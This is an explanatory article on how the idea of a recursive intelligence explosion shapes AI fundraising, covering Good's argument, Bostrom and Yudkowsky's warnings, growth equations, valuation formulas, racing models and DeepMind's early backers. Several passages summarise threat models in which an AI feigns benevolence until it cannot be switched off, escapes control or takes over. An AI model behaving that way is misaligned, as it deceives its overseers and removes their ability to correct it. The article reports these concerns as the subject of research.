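# Intelligence explosion narratives in AI fundraising and investment theses

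## The idea of an intelligence explosion and how AI companies raise money

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs because AI systems do the work of improving AI. This process, in which each system helps to build a more capable successor, is called recursive self-improvement. Writers on the subject usually describe it as ending in superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for half a century it was discussed mostly by a small group of mathematicians, philosophers and programmers, some of whom came to think that an intelligence explosion might end in human extinction. Since about 2010, founders and investors have also cited the idea as a reason to invest in AI companies and the data centres that serve them.

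### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In 1951, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking on the subject, credits Good with proposing the mechanism. Good (1959) reasoned in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He wrote that whether this led to utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

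The most widely quoted version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be better designers still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

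Most of Good's argument follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but the claim that the improvements would keep repeating does not. A machine that designs a slightly better machine starts an explosion only if the next improvement is not much harder to find than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason to expect this condition to hold.

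Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's paper usually leave out two parts. One is the opening sentence, where Good declared that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The other is a condition on his line about the last invention, which holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

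Good also addressed an objection about cost from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said that nobody should bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent one would cost only twice as much. This was only a guess, but if it was right, nearly all the value would come from the second half of the spending. Later investors in companies with large expenses and no product would need to believe something similar.

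Good had changed his mind by 1998. In a biographical note that Barrat found among the papers of Good's former assistant, Good wrote that "survival" in the opening sentence should probably read "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### The same premises, read as a warning

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did the most to turn Good's argument into a cause for alarm. The institute is a Californian nonprofit that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013.

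*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that a superintelligent system could threaten people without malice, because human survival uses energy and materials that a system pursuing almost any goal could use for something else. A badly designed system might act benevolently until it was too strong to switch off. If the intelligence explosion were sudden, it would happen before people still working on safety measures could finish. Yudkowsky and colleagues also wrote that well-designed AI could bring "similarly enormous benefits", and that those benefits, together with the competitive advantage AI gives its owner, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

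In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later tried to fill the gap in Good's reasoning. He wrote that the open question is the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a system gets by using its gains in intelligence to become more intelligent. He illustrated this with *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one, and small differences in *k* matter a great deal. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

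Yudkowsky was careful to say that uranium proves nothing about minds. He used the number to separate positions that people were already defending:

- If *k* is below one, the result is a "fizzle". An amount of work *w* buys an improvement of only log(*w*), reinvesting that gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), and the series soon stops rising. AI as able as a great mathematician might be possible and still not be worth what it costs to build.
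- With *k* slightly above one there is "combustion". AI adds to economic growth gradually, as earlier technologies did, and no single system contributes more than a sliver of the total.
- When *k* is well above one and the returns come quickly, there is an "explosion". One system rewrites its own software, acquires more hardware and pulls away before anybody else can respond.

Yudkowsky was not writing about shareholders, but his three cases also apply to them. In a fizzle, investors who had paid for more than a company's present products would lose heavily. Combustion might enrich the whole industry without letting any one company dominate it. Only an explosion would give a single company a lead so large that rivals could not catch up, which would justify spending almost any amount to finish first.

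The idea of an intelligence explosion also frightened Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might well have no rival, and be able to bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it. It could end disease, poverty and ageing, but with a carelessly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, it would turn the Earth into a factory. Yudkowsky agreed that the outcome depends entirely on the system's goals. The premises about self-improvement therefore imply that the system would be very powerful, but whether that power would be a blessing or a catastrophe depends on a further premise about its goals.

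Profit also depends on a more demanding premise, that the machine will do what its owners want and the world will still honour their shares afterwards. Bostrom counted a version of this among the dangers, since the builders might make a superintelligence that served only themselves or "those who commissioned it". He still favoured developing the technology with great care and as soon as possible, because someone would probably build it eventually and it could protect humanity from other threats, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. A decade later, his book *Superintelligence* made such warnings far better known. The summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on people, and raises the question of how to achieve a "controlled detonation".

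### What investors buy

A company that needs more money than it earns can sell shares, which are claims on a fraction of whatever the company turns out to be worth. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have such high training costs that they have sold shares to several kinds of investors with different motives.

Venture investors buy into private companies early, mostly with money they manage for pension funds, endowments and wealthy families. Many of these companies fail, and a fund's returns usually depend on the few that earn back many times the original investment. This makes venture investors more willing than most people to back a plan that will probably fail, if the return from success would be large enough.

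Strategic investors are companies, such as chip makers and cloud providers, that want business benefits as well as a return on their shares. A cloud provider that invests in a frontier lab may get much of the money back as payment for compute (the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI models). It may also gain early access to the lab's models, or keep a rival from getting that access. A high price paid by a strategic investor is therefore weaker evidence of what it believes about superintelligence.

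Public shareholders buy on a stock exchange once the company has filed a prospectus (in the United States, Form S-1), which sets out its finances and risks for the securities regulator. They cannot negotiate terms, but they can sell on any trading day, and the price moves with the news. Misstatements in a prospectus carry legal liability, so a company tends to be more guarded there than its founders are in a private meeting. Unlike shareholders, the lenders who finance part of data centre construction receive interest and no share of a windfall, so an intelligence explosion could do little for them beyond making repayment more likely.

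News reports usually give a private company's price as a post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company implied by its latest funding round, including the new money. If investors pay $200 million for new shares that amount to a tenth of a start-up, its post-money valuation is $2 billion. The investors therefore valued the business at $1.8 billion before their money arrived.

The $2 billion valuation applies the price of the newest shares to every share, even though the newest shares, unlike the founders', often carry a right to be repaid first if the company does badly. Nobody has paid that much for the whole company, and perhaps nobody would. Sceptics also have few ways to bet against a private company, so the price mainly reflects the views of investors who chose to buy.

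Investors can put a value on a company before it has a product. Drug developers, for example, sell shares for years before a regulator approves anything they make. When a company has customers, investors can start from a multiple of its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Without customers, they are paying for the people, whatever those people have already built, and a small chance of a very large outcome. A one-in-a-hundred chance at a company worth $300 billion is worth $3 billion on paper, before allowing for the wait or for dilution from later share sales.

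### A business plan for taking over the world

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson connected Good's argument to venture investing. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the two writers' blog posts debating self-improving AI. In the opening post, Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing the business plan of a fictional firm, UberTool. The firm plans to spend millions on a set of tools that improve one another, selling a few minor patents but keeping the important advances to itself. Once its costs have fallen far enough, it will suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson wrote that with gains that large, "even a very tiny probability" of success might tempt an investor, but the investor would still need a reason to believe the probability was even that high.

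Hanson's own answer drew on the work of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never gained outsized power, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools become powerful through thousands of small insights from a wide community, and that these insights spread from one group to another. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was flawed because a mouse does not improve its user's brain, whereas an AI that rewrote its own thinking would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. Engelbart's history is good evidence about people with better tools, but it counts for less as AI systems take over more of the research.

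Yudkowsky wrote that he would be highly sceptical of an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who truly believed in such a plan would not act that way. The same test is useful for judging real pitches. James Miller, a guest in the debate, argued that once cheap human-level AI was plainly coming, governments would find the prize for winning so large that each would take chances with safety, even if all of them would prefer to go slowly together. Hanson objected that there need not be a race to win. For an investor, the main question is how much the expected return rises when the company becomes more likely to finish first. Within two years, the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company, were looking for investors.

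### When a warning draws attention

The problem may have been an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk even though the idea is already public. Bostrom's example is an adversary who could do harm in countless ways and does not know which to choose. If defenders talk constantly about viral attacks, the adversary learns where to look, and the better the defenders identify their worst weakness, the more they help the adversary. Keeping quiet is not a simple solution, because a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea suggests that it is valuable.

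Bostrom accepted that studying threats to human existence could do more harm than good, though he thought such work probably helps on balance. He did not apply the attention hazard to AI investors, and the concept fits them imperfectly because they are not adversaries and mostly don't intend harm. Any harm would come from their money speeding up a dangerous technology or making its builders less careful. It would also depend on the warning being true, since investors would only lose their money if self-improvement stalled. The concept otherwise fits well, because Good's argument had been in print since 1965 and later writers made it more prominent. A footnote in Bostrom's own paper says that a self-enhancing intelligence would become extremely powerful and, unless rightly designed, a severe threat. An investor could act on the first claim and ignore the second, so people who meant to warn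 about the technology may also have shown investors where to seek the largest returns.

Answers to that question often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The easiest to establish is that a pitch included the idea of an intelligence explosion. A slide deck, investor letter or prospectus can confirm this, but it shows only what the seller chose to mention.

It is a stronger claim to say that the idea affected the price investors paid. An investor can hear a pitch about superintelligence but invest because of the company's revenue, or because a larger company would want to hire its team. Showing an effect on price requires a valuation that those ordinary reasons cannot explain, or credible testimony from the investors. The idea can affect the price even if the pitch never mentions it, because some investors already believe in an intelligence explosion.

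The hardest claim to support is that warnings about AI affected the price investors paid, separately from promises about it. A promise that AI will cure every disease and a warning that it may kill everyone both imply that it will be powerful, so the warning must do something more to have its own effect. It might reach investors whom the promise did not, make the founders seem sincere, or make second place look intolerable. Warnings can also lower the price by inviting regulation, lawsuits and delay, so even the direction of their effect is uncertain without evidence from actual deals.

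## How self-improvement becomes an expected payoff

Robin Hanson's imaginary venture capitalist needed a reason to believe that a self-improving firm had even a tiny chance of success. Investors who make the argument in earnest rely on five premises, each of which depends on those above it:

1. AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.
2. The speed-up compounds, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.
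3. The company in front gains a decisive lead, an advantage so large that rivals cannot catch up.
4. That company captures much of the economy.
5. Its shareholders can collect their part of the proceeds.

An investor who gives each of the five premises a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the whole chain a 1-in-32 chance. A 1-in-32 chance at $50 trillion is worth about $1.6 trillion on paper, so the investor can doubt every premise and still want to buy.

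### AI that does AI research

The evidence is strongest for the premise that AI speeds up AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

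Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was holding it back. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated that for progress to keep accelerating without extra staff or training compute, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. Shareholders only need this self-sustaining acceleration to start before the company runs out of money.

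### The growth condition

Whether the speed-up compounds depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI adds research labour, but good ideas become harder to find. Economists describe the balance with this equation:

dA/dt = k L^a A^(1−b)

Here *A* measures how efficiently the software turns compute into research work, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *L* is the amount of research labour and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a*, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If *a* is 0.7, doubling the labour raises the speed by only 62%. The exponent *b* measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. With a fixed human staff and any positive *b*, the percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises.

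Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through what happens once AI supplies all the labour. *L* then equals the available compute, *C*, multiplied by the software's efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = k C^a A^(1+a−b)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, k C^a A^(a−b). If *a* exceeds *b*, the growth rate rises with every improvement, even if the company buys no more chips. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If *a* is smaller, the software keeps improving, but by a shrinking percentage each year.

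Suppose that *a* is 0.7, *b* is 0.5 and the software starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year. The first doubling takes about eight months, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity after five years. If *b* is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is the same kind as Yudkowsky's *k* for neutrons, but it depends on quantities that economists can try to measure.

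Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The curve can only hold until growth meets some limit, and one such limit is the time each round of self-improvement takes. Ord shows that if each round has a minimum length, growth can outrun every exponential but cannot reach infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. An investor needs only a large, lasting lead, so this limit weakens the argument less than it might seem to.

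Historical data do not reveal *a* and *b* separately, but they give a rough idea of the ratio *a*/*b*, which has to exceed 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about 18 months.

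Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides the yearly growth in AI efficiency on fixed tasks (0.92 in logarithmic units) by the growth in research staff at frontier labs (0.86), which gives a central estimate of 1.07. By this estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so it includes both progress that peters out and progress that accelerates sharply. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives estimates above and below 1 and criticizes the quality of the data behind them.

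### Bottlenecks

The equation assumes that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli drops this assumption and finds that an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people do not become the bottleneck. This second condition holds in 85% of the simulations, the efficiency condition in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Still, efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the runs, and uncertainty about its growth rate matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. An investor's confidence in the second premise therefore depends heavily on that growth rate, which is poorly measured.

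Experiments also need compute. If a lab can replace big experiments with cleverer small ones, having many automated researchers is valuable even when the number of chips is fixed. But if every good idea needs a test near the scale of the largest models, most of those researchers would be waiting for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI labs divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a lab swaps one for the other when relative prices change. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but eventually cannot if it is below 1. Their baseline estimate was 2.58. When they counted experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10, statistically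 indistinguishable from zero. In that case a software-only explosion would require ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With only 27 observations and much imputed data, they could not establish which version was right.

A compute bottleneck would weaken the case for investing in a small lab with brilliant software, but could strengthen the bargaining position of whoever owned the chips.

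### From a head start to a fortune

Compounding matters to the pitch because ordinary growth does not widen a proportional lead. If two companies' software improves at a continuous rate of 100% a year and one is three months ahead, its software stays 1.28 times as efficient as its rival's. With the explosive growth in the example above, the same three-month lead produces a ratio of 1.35 after one year, 3 after four years and 32 after four years and nine months. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argued in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", in a passage that Whitfill and Wu quote.

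All this assumes that the follower stays three months behind, but employees change jobs, companies publish results, and spies steal files. If rivals could copy each advance within a month, the 32-fold lead in the example would shrink to about fourfold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and there is no prize for speed. Much less copying than this could still make the investment a poor one.

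Price competition could do the same. If two companies sell systems of similar ability, each can win customers by charging slightly less, and the price moves towards the cost of running the chips. The technology might transform the economy while most of the gains went to its users. The fourth premise therefore requires both a powerful machine and a long period in which nobody else can offer a near substitute.

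The system must also be good at things that customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" ability at improving AI from "broad" ability at economically valuable work, and narrow ability could improve much faster. Chan and colleagues point out that even a generally superhuman system might have to wait for physical experiments, specialised materials and regulators.

### Whether shareholders can collect

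The fifth premise could fail even if the machine did exactly what its owners wanted. A government that believed one company was about to gain a decisive military advantage might take control of it, with or without compensation. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of such an advantage could also tempt a rival state to threaten or take pre-emptive action.

Taxation is a milder possibility. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote to Chen's specification, models a leap in AI that multiplies total consumption by ten but halves that of ordinary households. If the government taxes the owners of AI at 30%, those households end up with three and a half times their original consumption, even when more than a quarter of the proceeds is wasted. A government would have plenty of reason to collect such a tax, so shareholders would have to allow for it.

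A negotiated pause would not change ownership, but it would delay the payoff or keep the self-improvement loop from starting. In September 2026 Amodei himself called for slower development of AI capabilities, to give safety research and institutions time to catch up.

### The value of a small chance

The premises fit into a short formula for the value of a company:

V = B + d p w s S

*B* is the value of the ordinary business, and the rest of the formula is the value of the long shot. *S* is the payoff if the long shot succeeds, and *d* is the discount for waiting for it. *p* is the chance that a decisive self-improvement loop happens, which covers the first three premises. *w* is the chance that this company wins if the loop happens, and *s* is the chance that investors then survive and can collect.

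The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company's ordinary business is worth $300 billion. The prize is $50 trillion, which is what a permanent profit of $2.5 trillion a year would be worth at twenty times earnings. Let *d* be 0.6, roughly the discount for five years at 11% a year. Investors put *p* at 0.05, *w* at 0.25 and *s* at 0.8. Then:

V = $300bn + (0.6 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.8 × $50,000bn) = $600bn

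Half of the valuation comes from an event that investors give a 5% chance of happening. An ordinary revenue forecast could not justify the valuation, nor could a disappointing quarter refute it. The formula is also easy to abuse, because nobody can check *p* or *S*, and doubling either one doubles the value assigned to that event.

Now suppose a respected scientist warns that self-improving AI is closer than people think and may escape control. Investors believe both claims, so they raise *p* to 0.10 and lower *s* to 0.6, and the company's value rises to $750 billion.

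The warning also raises the payoff to racing, which is the amount an investor's expected return rises when the company becomes more likely to finish first. One percentage point of *w* was worth $12 billion before the warning and is worth $18 billion after it, so a plan to spend $15 billion on chips to add one point would now make money instead of losing it. Meanwhile, the chance that the loop happens and investors get nothing from it, p(1−s), has risen from 1% to 4%.

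### When a warning raises the payoff to racing

In the formula, an extra unit of *w* is worth d p s S. A warning that leaves the discount and the prize unchanged therefore raises the payoff to racing whenever it raises the product of *p* and *s*. In the example, that product rose from 0.04 to 0.06. Because *p* had doubled, the warning would have raised the payoff as long as *s* stayed above 0.4.

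This means a warning is most likely to make racing more attractive to people who had barely considered the idea. An investor whose *p* rises from 1% to 5% will find racing more attractive even if *s* drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Someone who already put *p* at 80% has little room to raise it, so the warning mostly lowers their *s*. Bostrom's attention hazard follows the same pattern.

Chen's model of share prices contains the same product, the yearly chance of an AI "singularity" multiplied by the chance that people survive it. If the yearly chance is 0.5% and there is no risk of extinction, AI stocks trade at 15.5 times their dividends. If the chance doubles to 1% and a fifth of singularities end in extinction, they trade at 20.5 times. Chen's investors buy for a different reason, as insurance against losing their incomes to AI, but a higher chance of a singularity still raises the price, even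 with the added risk of extinction.

The sign reverses when *s* falls faster than *p* rises. A frightening warning could lead a government to regulate the winner's profits or seize the company. The last column below shows such a case, where *s* falls to 0.3. In the column before it, the warning also prompts new rivals to enter, which cuts this company's chance of winning.

| | Before the warning | After the warning | New rivals also enter | Seizure also becomes likelier |
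|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive loop, *p* | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance this company wins, *w* | 25% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Chance investors can collect, *s* | 80% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Value of the company, *V* | $600bn | $750bn | $570bn | $525bn |
| Value of one point of *w* | $12bn | $18bn | $18bn | $9bn |
| Chance of the bad branch, p(1−s) | 1% | 4% | 4% | 7% |

When new rivals enter, the company is worth less than before the warning, but each point of *w* is worth 50% more. The share price can therefore fall while the incentive to race grows. The seizure case also shows that p(1−s) does not measure catastrophe, because the bad branch includes worlds where everyone survives and only the shareholders lose.

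Safety measures can increase the incentive too. If better controls brought *s* back up to 0.8 while *p* stayed at 0.10, the bad branch would shrink to 2%, but one point of *w* would be worth $24 billion. Gan reaches a related conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, the audits can lower the risk but don't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

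### Losses that stop at the stake

The formula has no negative term for catastrophe. An investor who puts $1 billion into a company can lose at most $1 billion, whether a competitor wins, the research fails or the AI kills a million people, because limited liability protects shareholders from claims beyond what they paid in. The victims, who had no share in the upside, bear the rest of the loss.

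Suppose instead that the company had to pay *H* whenever its own system led to the bad branch, and that the whole branch counted as harm. The value of *w* would then depend on p[sS − (1−s)H]. With the numbers above, the warning raises the payoff to racing only if *H* is below about $33 trillion. No court could collect that much from a company, so in practice the cap remains.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that investors' fear of dying in a catastrophe may not restrain them. If the winner's machine might ruin everyone, the expected harm lowers the loser's payoff as much as the winner's, so it cancels out when a player compares the two positions, and only the prize is left. In Tan's model, players deploy even when their expected payoff is negative, and a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they do so.

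The cancellation is exact only if holding back does nothing to make the world safer. That is nearly true for a small shareholder, whose money hardly changes the odds of disaster, but doubtful for a lab with a third of the market. Tan proposes to restore the missing term through liability, or to shrink the prize by making the winner share it. Liability would not help much against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Tan replies that liability still deters beforehand, because the same failures also cause smaller disasters that courts could punish.

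Gan models three labs whose speed adds to the danger, and estimates how much this restrains them. The model starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Racing labs take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that beats top human experts. A common speed limit chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Labs exceed that limit partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it adds, but mostly because they are competing for the prize. Gan fitted the strength of that competition to an assumed racing speed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

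In other models, greater danger does slow a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. If they are level and not too far beyond what safety research can handle, both pause, and a higher hazard makes pausing more likely. Tan accepts that restraint can be stable if players choose it before the race begins, but applies the cancellation to a race already under way. So the disagreement is mostly about whether rivals can still respond to each other's restraint.

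*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster but put their own payoff at risk. Their choices followed the state of the competition rather than the level of risk. This fits badly with any formula that assumes people carefully multiply *p* by *s*, and suggests that being behind may matter more than either.

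### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of such a race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), predates the large valuations of today's AI companies. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *z*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *z* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *z* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *z*.

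Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* = 1, they consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

When n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level z by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth z × e to the team, where e is the level of enmity. But the team already has a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *x* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at z = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make every team less careful. A larger *μ* makes them more careful, because differences in skill then matter more than cuts in safety.

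Information makes the race more dangerous than this. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If all the capabilities are public, a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
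| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always the safest case in the model. Which of the other two cases is worse depends on the parameter values. Public information can be the safer of the two when both *μ* and *e* are low.

The model's weak point for studying investors is the prize, which Armstrong and colleagues fix at 1 for every team. Its value doesn't fall when rivals copy the winner or governments tax it, or rise when a warning makes people take superintelligence more seriously. In the model, some team always wins, no team can decline to race, and no outside investor decides how many teams there are. The model can therefore show how competition reduces safety once everyone believes in the prize, but not how a warning might create that belief.

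It describes a shareholder's finances rather well. In money terms, someone who owns shares in only one company has *e* = 1, because they lose the same stake whether a rival takes the whole market or a disaster happens. A fund that owns shares in several competing labs has a lower *e*, so it has less reason to want any of them to cut corners.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) relaxes two of these assumptions for a race between countries, by letting the size of the winner's advantage vary and letting each side choose a moratorium. A smaller advantage makes a mutual moratorium stable. Greater certainty that superintelligence is possible favors racing, much as a higher *p* favors investment.

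A warning can also reveal how far ahead its author is. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. A competitor who sees the proof learns that rushing is riskier than it thought, but also that the lab is probably more advanced. The competitor speeds up only if the second lesson outweighs the first. Labs with the most to lose from being chased publish less often, so in one of Ding's examples 18% of advanced labs publish their findings, compared with 28% of the others.

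Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even when they provoke a rival, if the lab publishes them only to help people prevent an accident that would also hurt the lab. Otherwise, the lab would not have published them. An outside reward for publishing removes this guarantee. In the same example, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the warnings still slightly lower the chance of an accident. With a larger reward, the rival speeds up every time, and the warnings raise that chance. Ding counts publicity as such a reward, and a higher share price would work the same way.

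## How the first AGI companies found their investors

In 2010, most AI researchers avoided talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and almost no investors were looking for it. The few people who took the idea seriously tended to know one another. Many of them met at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Yudkowsky's institute had started with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and with Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook. Thiel was also one of the institute's largest donors. At the summit, people hoping to build a superintelligence could meet Thiel, who had the money to fund them, as well as the people who feared it most.

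### DeepMind's first $2 million

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer from London, went to the Summit in 2010 with Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. They were starting DeepMind with a third founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis already knew how little London had to offer founders looking for investment. His biographer Sebastian Mallaby said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that when Hassabis tried to raise money for a games company in the late 1990s, a self-described venture capitalist took him to a boozy lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader.

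According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky in California, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year and knew that Thiel loved chess, according to Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which follows a *New York Times* report. At a party in Thiel's house, he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day to make their pitch, and later invested about $2.25 million.

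Mallaby rounds this to $2 million and says that it bought half the company. If so, the post-money valuation was about $4.5 million. At that price, even a very small chance of success could justify investing. A one-in-a-thousand chance at a company worth $10 billion is worth $10 million on paper, more than twice the valuation implied by Thiel's investment. The idea of AGI helped DeepMind raise money but did not earn it a high valuation. Mallaby says Hassabis accepted such poor terms because he had "no plan B", and nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away.

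It is less clear that Thiel invested because he expected an intelligence explosion. *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's book, on the forum LessWrong, says Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet. Shortform's *#870* (2026), a summary of a Mallaby interview, gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Most venture firms drop a deal if a few partners object, but Thiel let his partners follow their own convictions. Nosek argued for DeepMind when most investors considered AI a dead end, and flew to London for its board meetings. Founders Fund's unusual decision rule may have mattered as much as the investors' beliefs about superintelligence.

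Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, had come to worry about AI through Yudkowsky's essays and became a major donor to safety research. He has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, and that his fund invested in the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. People often mistakenly name him alongside Thiel as one of its original backers.

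By late 2012, *Book review* reports, Thiel had declined to invest further in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby also describes partners at Founders Fund asking where the product was, and Hassabis replying that this was the biggest invention in human history. The two explanations are compatible, and either counts against the view that the superintelligence story strongly influenced investors, since it did not keep the most sympathetic investor in Silicon Valley interested for three years.

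Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $658 million, according to Mallaby. The price is weak evidence of belief in an intelligence explosion, because Google was a strategic buyer that could use the team, and other companies wanted DeepMind too. Facebook offered more, according to *Book review*, but Hassabis decided that Mark Zuckerberg could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk also tried to buy the company, but Hassabis turned him down, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute.

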